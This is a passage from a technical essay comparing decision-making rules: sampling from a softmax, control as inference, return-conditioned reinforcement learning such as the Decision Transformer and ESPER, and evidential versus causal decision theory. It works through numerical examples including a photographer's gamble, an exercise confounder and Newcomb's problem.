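None of this gives the agent a reason to sample. Suppose the person with the phone adds to her list an outcome that neither method can produce, such as the colleague resigning in anger, and that it is as far below no answer as no answer is below an answer. On a scale from 0 for the resignation to 1 for an answer, no answer has a utility of 0.5, so the expected utility of phoning is 0.9 and that of emailing is 0.7. Phoning is still better, but if she treats these numbers as chances of success, conditions on success and samples, she now phones 56% of the time instead of 67%. Adding an impossible outcome has changed her behaviour, which can't happen to an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility.

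### When sampling is the best thing to do

Sampling can be exactly optimal if the agent has to pay for departing from her prior. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) consider an agent who starts with an action prior p(a) and chooses a new distribution q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) u(a) − (1/γ) D(q ‖ p).

The first term is expected utility. The second is an information cost, which grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from the prior. To find the best q, define the softmax distribution

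q*(a) = p(a) exp(γ u(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms, solving for u(a) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

(1/γ) [ln Z − D(q ‖ q*)].

Only the divergence depends on q, and it is smallest only when q equals q*, so the softmax is the unique optimum. At very high precision, the information penalty for departing from the prior becomes negligible and the agent takes the best action. At a precision near zero, that penalty dominates and the agent follows its prior.

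In the phone example, with equal priors and a precision of 1.73, the best policy is to phone with probability 2/3. She then gets an answer 66.7% of the time, and subtracting an information penalty of 0.033 gives a score of 0.634. Always phoning gets an answer 80% of the time but has a penalty of 0.4, so it scores only 0.4. Choosing by coin toss has no penalty and scores 0.6. Sampling is therefore best when the penalty is included, but this is a different problem from her original one, in which only getting an answer counted.

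Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, derive the active inference rule for choosing actions in the same way, with G as the quantity to minimise. They treat the prior as a habit that the agent gradually updates from her behaviour. This can remove the reason to sample. If the prior comes to match her average behaviour, and she only faces the choice between phoning and emailing, then always phoning no longer departs from her habit and carries no information penalty. A penalty remains only if she needs to act differently in different situations.

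Control engineers have used the same cost for a more practical reason. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), an agent can change the probabilities of what happens next, at a cost equal to the divergence of the new probabilities from those that would hold if it did nothing. In the paper's smallest example, the agent can bias a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Forcing tails every time would cost 0.69, more than the 0.5 for leaving the coin alone.

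With this information penalty, the main equation of planning becomes linear, so a program can solve it without searching through the actions. Todorov tested the method on shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers. He set the penalty for each step before the destination so high that the information penalty hardly mattered. After rounding down, his program found the correct path lengths about five times faster than standard dynamic programming. In a machine repair problem, a policy from his method performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy performed 64% worse. Todorov used the information penalty to make the computation easier, and he judged the results by how close they came to ordinary optimal control.

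Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, write the whole cost of a plan as a divergence, which makes finding the optimal behaviour an inference problem. One of their examples is moving a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The solution gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right. To carry out the plan, they took the most probable action at each step and broke ties at random, rather than sampling actions in proportion to their probabilities.

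### Where the cost comes from

Ortega and Braun give both a mathematical and a physical argument for the information cost. The mathematical argument assumes that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability p of what remains, rises as p falls, and is the same whether the narrowing happens in one stage or two. Because probabilities multiply across stages and costs add, the cost must be proportional to −ln p. The physical argument is that pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p. They extend this to setting a coin, a door or a train, but each needs its own conversion rate between information and energy.

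The physical argument explains the logarithm better than it explains why the penalty should apply to a person choosing between two actions. Suppose she already knows that phoning works 80% of the time and emailing 40%. To pick the better action she only has to compare the two numbers, while sampling from a softmax also requires her to turn them into probabilities and draw at random. Yet the formula penalizes her for always phoning and gives no penalty for tossing a coin. The physical argument doesn't set the precision either, because the conversion rate varies from device to device. Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to relate their penalty to the running time and memory of algorithms.

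Ortega and Braun do address a second problem, which is that deciding how much to deliberate also takes effort. An agent who explicitly balanced utility against information costs would have a harder problem than one who only maximised utility. If she also had to economise on solving that problem, she would face another, and so on without end. In Ortega and Braun's answer, the agent searches at random for the best option until her resources run out, without reasoning about her limits at all. The softmax is an outside observer's description of what she does.

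In the phone example, suppose ideas come to her at random from an even prior and she takes the best of five. She phones unless all five were emailing, so her probability of phoning is 31/32, or 97%. Conditioning on five successes also gave 97%, but the match depends on the prior. If the prior is instead her habit of emailing nine times in ten, taking the best of five ideas gives a 41% probability of phoning, whereas conditioning on five successes gives 78%. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between random search and a softmax shrinks exponentially as the number of draws rises. Since both eventually settle on the best option, the difference has to disappear, so we learn little from the theorem about someone who considers only a few ideas.

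The regress also returns if she tries to choose the best time to stop. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, an agent draws numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps the highest, losing 0.02 for each draw. The optimal number of draws is about 35, but she would have to know the distribution of the numbers to calculate it. She avoids the regress only if something else stops her. Sweeney and colleagues describe another of Ortega and Braun's models, in which Nature privately sets the penalty for continuing and can end the deliberation at any time.

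An agent who searches in this way finds ideas by chance, but she always takes the best one she has found, so her choice isn't random.

### A prior for deciding what to consider

Even if the agent has good reason to search selectively, it's debatable whether her actions should have prior probabilities. Priors over hypotheses have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others, and favouring simple hypotheses is a reasonable way to divide the total. Expected utilities have no fixed total, so learning that phoning works better than she thought is no reason to think worse of emailing. If two plans lead to the same results, the simpler one doesn't have higher expected utility unless simplicity itself has some benefit. On this view, an action prior that favours simple or familiar plans is an unjustified bias.

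The best defence is that an agent usually has far too many plans to examine them all. It has to consider them in some order, and habit, imitation and analogy with past problems can bring good plans to mind early. A bias towards simple plans may also do little harm, because a problem with only complicated solutions is often too hard to solve.

This is a good argument for using a prior to decide which plans to examine, but it doesn't justify counting the prior again after scoring them. Suppose the person thinks of emailing first because she usually emails. She gives it a 0.4 chance of success, then thinks of phoning, gives it 0.8, and phones. Conditioning on success instead multiplies these scores by the priors, 0.9 for emailing and 0.1 for phoning, so she usually emails even though she has worked out that phoning is better.

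Her habit could still be useful after scoring if the scores were unreliable. Perhaps she emails so often because emailing has worked well, in which case the habit is evidence about how likely emailing is to succeed. Bayesian decision theory uses that evidence to revise the 0.8 and the 0.4, so it doesn't need a separate prior over actions. It can also account for other advantages of simple plans without one. If a simple rule is easier for colleagues to follow, that consequence affects the rule's expected utility.

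### Why an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to randomise

If the person phones with probability r, her expected utility is

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.4r.

This increases up to r = 1, so any chance of emailing makes her worse off. With any number of actions, choosing at random gives a weighted average of their expected utilities, so an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers it to taking the best action. Being unsure of the success rates doesn't change this, because EU(a) already averages over that uncertainty. Sampling can help an agent explore, but an expected-utility planner can include the value of the information each action would provide and still take the best one.

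This argument doesn't apply to information costs, because the cost of an action then depends on the probability the agent gives it, so the objective is no longer a weighted average of fixed values. Gottwald and Braun show the same effect with three options and a reward for entropy. Minimising expected cost alone puts all the probability on the best option, while adding the reward for entropy moves the solution towards equal probabilities. Ordinary costs of thinking don't have this effect. If working out a better answer takes ten minutes, an expected-utility agent can subtract the value of those ten minutes and then choose whether to spend them, without randomising.

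The argument covers one person whose coin toss affects the outcome only by choosing the action. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, being unpredictable can help because an opponent may anticipate the choice. Forgetting can make randomising worthwhile even for someone acting alone. Suppose a driver has to turn at the second of two identical junctions and can't remember whether she has passed the first. She will turn too early if she always turns, and miss the road if she never does. If she tosses a coin at each junction, she will take the right road one time in four.

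## A safe option against a gamble: when success can be luck

The person with the phone cared only about getting an answer, so she just had to compare probabilities. When some good outcomes are better than others, an agent also has to weigh a small chance of an excellent outcome against the certainty of a decent one. Which option looks better can then depend on the formula that links utility to success.

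Suppose a photographer can spend a week on a paid job, which has a utility of 1, or on a competition entry, which has a utility of 3 if she wins and 0 if she loses. She wins with probability 0.25, so the competition has an expected utility of 0.75 and she should take the job. These numbers are utilities, not amounts of money, so they already include her attitude to risk.

Now let her assume success and infer what she did. As in most work on control as inference, let the probability of success be proportional to exp(utility). With equal priors, the job gets a weight of exp(1) = 2.72. The competition's weight is an average over winning and losing:

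0.25 × exp(3) + 0.75 × exp(0) = 5.77.

The probability that she entered the competition is 5.77 / (5.77 + 2.72), or 68%, so the worse option is now the likelier one.

Either of two small changes reverses this. If she averages the utilities first and takes the exponential afterwards, the competition's weight is exp(0.75) = 2.12 and its probability is 44%. If the probability of success is the utility divided by 3, the job succeeds with probability 1/3 and the competition with probability 1/4. The competition's share is then 43%.

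| How she chooses | Probability of the competition | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.88 |
| Condition on success, exponential in utility | 68% | 0.83 |
| Put expected utility in the exponent | 44% | 0.89 |
| Condition on success, linear in utility | 43% | 0.89 |
| Take the action with the highest expected utility | 0% | 1 |

Sampling doesn't cause the 68%. If she always took the most probable action instead, she would choose the competition every time under the exponential form, for an expected utility of 0.75, and the job every time under the other two calculations.

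### Where the taste for risk comes from

Conditioning can't be the cause either, because the linear version also conditions on success and ranks the options correctly. Its conditioned beliefs are even more optimistic. If the photographer entered the competition and succeeded, the linear version implies that she certainly won, while the exponential version leaves a 13% chance that she lost. The linear ranking is still correct because it uses the true one-in-four chance of winning to calculate the competition's probability of success.

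A win counts three times as much as the job on the linear scale, but 7.4 times as much on the exponential scale, because exp(3) is 7.4 times exp(1). In terms of Castagnoli and Li Calzi's random targets, the exponential gives her higher targets. If the probability of success is exp(u − 3), the job meets her target only 14% of the time, compared with 33% on the linear scale.

An agent who uses the exponential form and takes the most likely action therefore still maximises expected utility, but its utility function is exp(u) instead of u. The axioms allow such preferences, though the photographer doesn't have them. A modeller could cancel the effect by using ln u as the reward, since exp(ln u) = u.

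Precision (γ) controls how strong the effect is. If the probability of success is proportional to exp(γu), she is more likely to take the job when γ is below about 0.26 and more likely to enter the competition when it is above that. At a precision of 4, she enters the competition 99.9% of the time, compared with 27% if expected utility is in the exponent. Higher precision therefore moves her towards the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is, rather than the action with the highest expected utility.

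The version of active inference that multiplies preferences into the model is equally risk-seeking if its preferred distribution is proportional to exp(u), because the calculation is then the same, as Gottwald and Braun showed. Expected free energy averages the log preferences instead. If the competition is pure chance and its result reveals nothing about hidden states, an agent using expected free energy at a precision of 1 enters 44% of the time.

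### Not letting the agent assume good luck

The standard explanation and repair come from Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Conditioning on success changes an agent's beliefs about events it can't control, as well as about its actions. If the photographer entered, conditioning on success raises her probability of having won from 25% to 87%.

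Levine compares this to letting the agent influence the world, at a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. The penalty is a KL divergence of 0.86 nats. An 87% chance of winning would give an expected utility of 2.61, and subtracting the penalty leaves 1.75, which is the logarithm of the competition's weight (5.77) and well above the job's 1. But the photographer can't influence the judges, unlike Todorov's agent, which could bias its coin by incurring the same kind of penalty.

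Levine's repair is to fit only the action probabilities and hold everything else at its true value. The agent looks for a distribution of the form q(a) p(o | a), where only q(a) is free, and makes it as close as possible to the target

p(a) p(o | a) exp(u(o)).

The factor p(o | a) is in both, so it cancels when the agent computes the divergence. The agent then has to maximise

Σ q(a) EU(a) − D(q ‖ p), summing over actions a.

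This is Ortega and Braun's objective with a precision of 1, so the solution is a softmax over expected utilities. The photographer therefore enters the competition 44% of the time.

In a problem with several steps, the repair changes how the value V of the next state s′ contributes to the value Q of an action. If r is the immediate reward, exact inference gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)), summing over next states s′,

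while the repaired version gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In the first formula, one very good next state can dominate the sum even when much more likely states are terrible. The formulas agree when each action has only one possible next state, so exact inference needs no correction in a deterministic world.

Levine concedes that fixing the dynamics by hand is a little unsatisfying, then shows that it amounts to structured variational inference, which approximates a distribution by another of restricted form. The algebra is right, but people usually restrict the form to save computation, and the photographer can compute the exact posterior in one line. The repaired answer is 0.56 nats away from that posterior, so it is worse as inference and better only as a decision. The decision is better because she controls her entry but not the result, an assumption about decisions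 that Bayes' theorem doesn't supply.

### Inferring a policy instead of an outcome

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) also avoids the problem, by doing without a success variable. It treats the whole policy, which fixes one action for each state, as the unknown. Each policy π has a weight of exp(J(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. This averages over luck before taking the exponential, so the policy with the highest expected reward is always the most probable. The photographer has only two policies, and the competition again has a probability of 44%.

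Tolpin compares his method with a success variable in a one-step problem where every reward is 0 or 1. The two methods give different probabilities but the same ranking. In the tram and bus problem, for instance, policy inference gives the tram 57% and an exponential success variable gives it 56%. A reversal like the photographer's needs at least three reward levels.

Policy inference can also differ from Levine's repair when an agent may face the same choice again. In another of Tolpin's examples, an agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting earns nothing and is equally likely to end the problem or return the agent to the same choice. Under policy inference, the agent chooses between always collecting, worth 1, and always waiting, worth 0, and collects with probability 73%. Levine's objective includes a bonus for the entropy of each choice, so waiting has some value because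 it may lead to another random choice. Under this objective, the agent collects with probability 55%.

Tolpin interprets the remaining randomness as uncertainty about preferences. The larger the difference in expected reward between two policies, the stronger the preference it expresses. If the photographer multiplied all her utilities by 4, her probability of entering the competition would fall from 44% to 27%. In Bayesian decision theory, this multiplication would not affect her choice, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Tolpin acknowledges this difference and says his method works best when reward sizes meaningfully express strength of preference.

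This gives the precision a meaning but gives the photographer no reason to sample, because she can average over uncertain preferences just as she does over uncertain chances.

Scaling up the rewards should bring the inferred behaviour closer to the best policy, and in Tolpin's blackjack experiment it did. The best policy loses 0.06 per game on average. The inferred one lost 0.19 with the original rewards, 0.14 with rewards ten times as large and 0.12 with rewards a hundred times as large. The reverse happened in the first instance of Triangle Tireworld, a planning problem in which a driver gets stuck if she has a flat tyre and no spare. Reducing the rewards to a fifth of their size raised the success rate from 47% to 57%. Larger rewards give good policies more weight in the exact posterior, so the lower success rate with full-size rewards probably comes from the approximate search for that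 posterior.

### Asking for a high return

Some machine learning systems literally condition on success. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019, and Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. Both train a network to predict an agent's action from its situation and its return, which is the total reward that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the network predicts the action that usually goes with it. After each reward, the program subtracts that reward from the target.

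The Decision Transformer feeds the history so far into a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. But the transformer doesn't seem essential. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller and simpler network matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a network would do with unlimited data and perfect training:

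π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) p(g | s, a) / p(g | s).

Here g is the return the user asks for, and β(a | s) is how often the agent in the records took action a in state s. This is Bayes' theorem again, with past behaviour as the action prior.

Suppose the photographer's records contain equal numbers of jobs and competitions. If she asks for a return of 3, she enters the competition every time, because the job can't provide it. Her expected utility is 0.75, which is worse than choosing between the two by tossing a coin. The exponential success variable gives the same result in the limit of very high precision. If she asks for 1, she always takes the job, because the competition never returns exactly 1. But she has to know the right number to ask for. If she asks for 2, no record matches, and the answer depends on how the network extrapolates.

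*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the general problem in the same way. When returns depend partly on chance, asking for a high return selects actions by how likely they are to produce one, not by their average return.

### Tests with real chance in them

Most of the usual test problems did not reveal this weakness because they involve little or no chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) therefore introduced three problems in which chance has a larger effect on the outcome.

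In the first example, one action always returns 1 and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The data come from 100,000 steps of random choices. One gamble has an average return of −2.5 but returns exactly 1 half the time. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 chooses this gamble a third of the time, so it averages −0.17, when always choosing the safe action would give it 1. More data wouldn't help, because the agent's conditional probabilities are already correct.

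The second is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first and can always force a win by playing well. It can also stack its pieces on the right, which wins if the opponent fails to block. Half the records come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always stacks on the right.

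The third is a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The records include games from both a random player and a trained one.

Paster and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the future reward from each action, and with their own repair, called ESPER. These are the best average returns, where 1 is the maximum:

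| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's score of 0.80 in Connect Four is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues write that methods that condition on a target return never scored above 0.2 in this game, which corresponds to winning 60% of the time. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In 2048, training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% made no difference to the Decision Transformer's results.

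Only the gambling task reproduces the photographer's problem, in which asking for a particular return differs from seeking a high average return. In 2048 the return is either 1 or 0, so asking for 1 means conditioning on the outcome that the agent should make as likely as possible. An agent conditioned this way still falls short because it copies the mixture of actions found in winning games, including games won by luck. Similarly, the person who conditioned on getting an answer still emailed a third of the time.

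### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which an agent comes close to the return it asks for:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes have that return.
- At each step, the probability that the world departs from a fixed deterministic rule is at most ε.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received.

The average gap between the requested return and the achieved return is then at most

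ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where H is the number of steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a deterministic world ε is zero, so the agent can ask for the best possible return and get it, provided that the records contain it. A little chance can do a lot of damage, though, because a return that takes luck is also rare in the records, which makes 1/α large. Suppose one action always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. An agent that asks for 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.1.

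In that example the agent could ask for 0.9 instead, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example where no target works. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, but makes up only a tenth of the records. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the rest. Both account for equally many successes in the records, so an agent that asks for 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the first would average 0.9. Asking for 0 does even worse. The action prior causes the problem, as it did with the habit of emailing, and dividing by the prior would again fix it.

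Their experiments used tasks with deterministic dynamics, so they tested the effect of coverage, not luck. In one, a moving point earns 1 in a central goal region and −1 in a ring around it. Random walks that reach the goal usually spend longer in the ring, so the records contain few positive returns, if any, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to get one. On most of the standard datasets they tried, methods that estimate values step by step did better. Conditioning on return worked well on a small set of good but imperfect human demonstrations.

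A February 2026 comment on *On Goal-Models* lists related faults. The online essay proposes describing an agent's goals as a model of how it wants the world to be. The commenter says that Decision Transformers are decent and need few resources, but don't reliably pick the action most likely to produce the requested outcome. The example with equally many successes fits this description. The photographer example doesn't, because the competition is her only way to get 3, so the mistake is in what she asked for. The comment also mentions confounded data and built-in assumptions about the agent's later actions.

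### Repairs for return conditioning

ESPER replaces each episode's return with an average that luck doesn't affect. It first learns to sort the episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict what the world will do next. It then labels each episode with the average return of its group, and trains a network to predict actions from these labels. For the photographer, the natural groups are jobs, with an average of 1, and competitions, with an average of 0.75, so asking for the highest label now leads to the job.

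Paster and colleagues support this by proving that an agent consistently gets what it asks for if and only if conditioning on the request leaves the probability of each next state, given the history, unchanged. Asking for a return of 3 breaks this condition because it raises the photographer's probability of winning from 25% to 100%. Levine's repair also keeps the agent from assuming good luck, but it restricts the distribution the agent fits, whereas ESPER changes what the agent conditions on.

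An agent can rank its actions correctly without meeting the theorem's condition, which is about getting the requested result. For example, the linear success variable also raises the photographer's probability of having won to 100%, yet the job ranks higher under it.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world behaves, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. An early version of the theorem was wrong. *Dichotomy of Control*, which proposes a rival repair, produced a counterexample, and the corrected version requires an agent that remembers the whole history. More fundamentally, an agent that picks the group with the best average return relies on an estimate of expected utility, and return conditioning was attractive partly because it seemed to make such estimates unnecessary. The Q-value regularized transformer, which *How to Provably Improve Return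 Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) cites, also reintroduces estimated action values.

Luck can also come from an opponent, because a high recorded return may only mean that the other player was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier fix that conditions on the return against a worst-case opponent. That return is accurate only if moves have deterministic results, so the fix can fail in games that involve chance.

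### When imitating success is safe

These failures seem to conflict with a more recent proof that imitating success can't make an agent worse. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers an agent that copies the actions from its successful episodes, where success is a yes-or-no event. He proves that this never lowers the probability of success from any state. In a one-step problem, the relative improvement is exactly

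(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)².

The person with the phone had success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. By the formula, conditioning raises her success rate by one ninth, from 60% to the 66.7% in the earlier table. When the actions are nearly equal, conditioning improves the success rate very little. In Russo's example, two options succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, and one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between random choice and the best option.

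The proof is compatible with the failures because it applies to whatever event counts as success. If the photographer defines success as a return of 3, always entering the competition doubles her success rate from 12.5% to 25% but lowers her expected utility from 0.88 to 0.75. Russo treats return thresholds as a proxy for the true objective that can speed up improvement or misdirect it. If the photographer counts any return of at least 1 as success, she takes the job 80% of the time and her expected utility is 0.95, higher than the 0.89 from the linear scale. With any threshold above 1 and up to 3, she always enters the competition.

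Russo also applies his result to language models fine-tuned on their own successful answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly interprets training on human preferences as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. Writing text involves no luck in the dynamics, since each new state is the old text plus the chosen word or word fragment. But Paster and colleagues count conversation among the tasks that involve chance.

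One round of imitation is cautious, but an agent can repeat it. Russo left open whether repetition always reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that it does for a broad class of problems, as long as the starting policy sometimes takes the necessary actions. Each round weights the actions by their expected returns, as in Toussaint and Storkey's repeated conditioning, so the photographer's odds of entering the competition shrink by a quarter each time, and her probability of entering is about 5% after ten rounds. With the exponential success variable, her odds would more than double each round, and her probability of entering would be 98% after five.

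## When the action and the success share a hidden cause

If people who take an action succeed more often than people who don't, the action may be helping them, or something else may lead them both to take the action and to succeed. In the second case, copying them achieves nothing, but conditioning on success still favours the action.

Suppose half of people are healthy, and 80% of the healthy exercise, compared with 20% of the others. Success is living to 80, and the healthy have a 90% chance of it, compared with 30% for the others. Unlike in real life, exercise doesn't change anyone's chance. Of 100 people, 40 healthy people and 10 others exercise. Of these, 36 of the healthy and 3 of the others live to 80, so the success rate among those who exercise is 78%. By the same calculation, it is 42% among those who don't.

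A woman who doesn't know whether she is healthy assumes that she will live to 80 and infers whether she exercised. Of the 60 people who succeed, 39 exercise, so she infers that she exercised with probability 65%. If she picks the more likely action instead of sampling, she always exercises. Dividing by the prior corrected the habit of emailing, but it doesn't help here because exercising and not exercising have equal priors. Levine's repair doesn't help either if she applies it to the two success rates, 0.78 with exercise and 0.42 without. With a utility of 1 for success, the softmax makes her exercise 59% of the time.

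All these calculations treat exercise as evidence of good health. To plan, she needs to know what would happen if she set the action herself, whatever her health would otherwise have led her to do. This is called an intervention, and the usual notation is do(a). Her choice then says nothing about her health, so her chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 whether or not she exercises. For a hidden state s, action a and outcome o, the two calculations are

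conditioning: p(o | a) = Σ p(o | s, a) p(s | a)

intervening: p(o | do(a)) = Σ p(o | s, a) p(s),

summing over states s. They differ only in the last factor. A planner that uses the second formula is indifferent to exercise and refuses it at any cost. If success has a utility of 1 and exercising costs 0.1, the results are:

| How she chooses | Probability of exercising | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
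| Condition on success, then sample | 60% | 0.54 |
| Take the action with the highest utility given the action | 100% | 0.50 |
| Condition on success with exercise as an intervention, then sample | 46% | 0.55 |
| Take the action with the highest utility under intervention | 0% | 0.60 |

(Both sampling rows use a probability of success that is linear in utility.)

She can't tell from the records alone which formula predicts her own results. If exercise made people healthy, in the same proportions, the records of the 100 people would be the same, but taking up exercise would raise her chance of success from 42% to 78%. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) makes the general point that two causal models can have the same joint distribution and still give different results for the same intervention. The agent therefore also needs a causal graph, a diagram with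 arrows from causes to effects. To represent an intervention on an action, it deletes the arrows leading into that action.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two formulas correspond to two theories of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in 1965. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* explains that this theory recommends the action with the highest news value, meaning the one the agent would most like to learn she will take. Learning that she will exercise is good news for the woman, so an evidential agent in her position would give up as much as 0.36 (the difference between 0.78 and 0.42) to exercise. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would bring about the best results, so a causal agent wouldn't give up anything to exercise.

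Causal and evidential decision theory both maximise expected utility. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that Savage's version needs a probability distribution over outcomes for each action, which can be either p(o | a) or p(o | do(a)). So maximising expected utility doesn't by itself prevent the mistake about exercise. An evidential agent, which uses p(o | a), makes that mistake without sampling or assuming success.

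It isn't always obvious which theory is right, though. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a 1% error rate has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. The evidential value of taking only the opaque box is $990,000, and that of taking both is $11,000. A causal agent reasons that she can't change what is in the opaque box, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever it contains. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

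Everitt and colleagues compare this with a problem much like the exercise example. A parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens. Petting a kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of people are infected, and 80% of the infected pet kittens, as do 20% of the uninfected. The evidential values are −7 for petting and −2 for refraining, so an evidential agent refrains. The causal values are −4 and −5, so a causal agent pets the kitten. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get, and conclude that the evidential theory does worse with kittens, the causal theory does worse with Newcomb's boxes, and neither is the final answer.

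One defence of the evidential theory is that agents usually know more about themselves than these examples allow. Suppose health affects exercise only by giving people an urge to exercise, which 80% of the healthy and 20% of the others feel. Once the woman notices the urge, her chance of success is 78% whether or not she acts on it, so exercising is no longer evidence that she will succeed. Ellery Eells developed a defence of this kind, and Simon Huttegger later revised it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's version gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem but needs questionable assumptions in another case, where a man flees to one of two cities and believes that Death has predicted his choice. The defence also requires that the agent can observe everything through which the hidden cause affects her choice.

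### Choices in sequence

An agent that makes a sequence of choices can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence, so Everitt and colleagues find two evidential theories. They find only one causal theory, because they prove that intervening on the rest of the policy doesn't change the prediction of the next observation.

An extended version of the kitten problem shows how the evidential theories can differ. An agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If she doesn't, she will always meet a kitten if she is healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting one if she is infected. If she meets one, she decides whether to pet it. Both evidential agents would leave it alone. An agent who counts only her next action as evidence values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so she goes. An agent who counts her whole policy as evidence takes her plan not to pet the kitten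 as a sign of health, even before she has met one. This lowers her probability of infection from 50% to 35% and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so she stays at home. The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet the kitten.

Causal agents can also pay for things that evidential agents don't need. In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The causal agent signs, because the contract makes the predictor expect her to take one box. The evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they refuse the contract. But they also decline a free look inside the opaque box, because they would take both boxes after seeing what was in it.

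### When conditioning and intervening agree

The difference disappears if nothing hidden influences the action. Then p(a | s) is the same for every hidden state s, so p(s | a) equals p(s) and the two formulas match. If everyone in the woman's model exercises with probability 0.5, healthy or not, conditioning on success leaves that probability unchanged. Shachter and Peot's equal priors are enough only if they hold within each hidden state. In the original example, they hold on average but not within either health group.

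*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) uses a related condition to explain why classical expected-utility theory didn't need interventions. If the agent's past observations and actions already determine its next action, the agent learns nothing new about the hidden state by taking that action.

The usual active inference model meets the condition too. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, give the plan π its own factor. With the model's parameters fixed, their joint distribution is

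p(π) p(s₁) Π p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, π) Π p(oₜ | sₜ).

The initial state s₁ doesn't depend on the plan, and no hidden state influences the plan. The agent infers states separately under each plan. If health is part of the initial state, exercising and not exercising both lead to success with probability 0.6. Risk and ambiguity are also the same for both plans, so they have the same expected free energy, G. With equal priors, the agent therefore exercises half the time. G depends on what the agent believes about her health but not on whether she is healthy, so using G to set p(π) doesn't restore the link between her actual health and her choice of plan.

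She may still exercise when doing so raises G, but only because she samples her actions. If exercising adds 0.1 to G, she does it 47.5% of the time at a precision of 1 and almost never at a very high precision. An agent that conditions on success in the original model ranks the actions wrongly, so it exercises more often as its precision rises.

A model can satisfy the condition and still be wrong. If a modeller leaves out health and copies the success rates of 78% and 42% from the records, nothing hidden influences exercise in the model, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. An active inference agent and a causal expected-utility agent then both favour exercise. Everitt and colleagues observe that moving uncertainty out of the hidden state and into ordinary chance leaves the evidential agents' choices unchanged but can change the causal agent's. They know of no general rule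 for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) use an explicit intervention, do(a), to predict the outcomes of an action. They also treat the preferred distribution as an intervention on the outcomes instead of as evidence. The agent therefore infers nothing about hidden causes from the outcomes it wants, and each action's weight is the exponential of its expected log preference. The information gain disappears, as it did in Kouw's derivation before he added a constraint. The traveller would again take the tram 71% of the time.

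### Models that mistake their own actions for evidence

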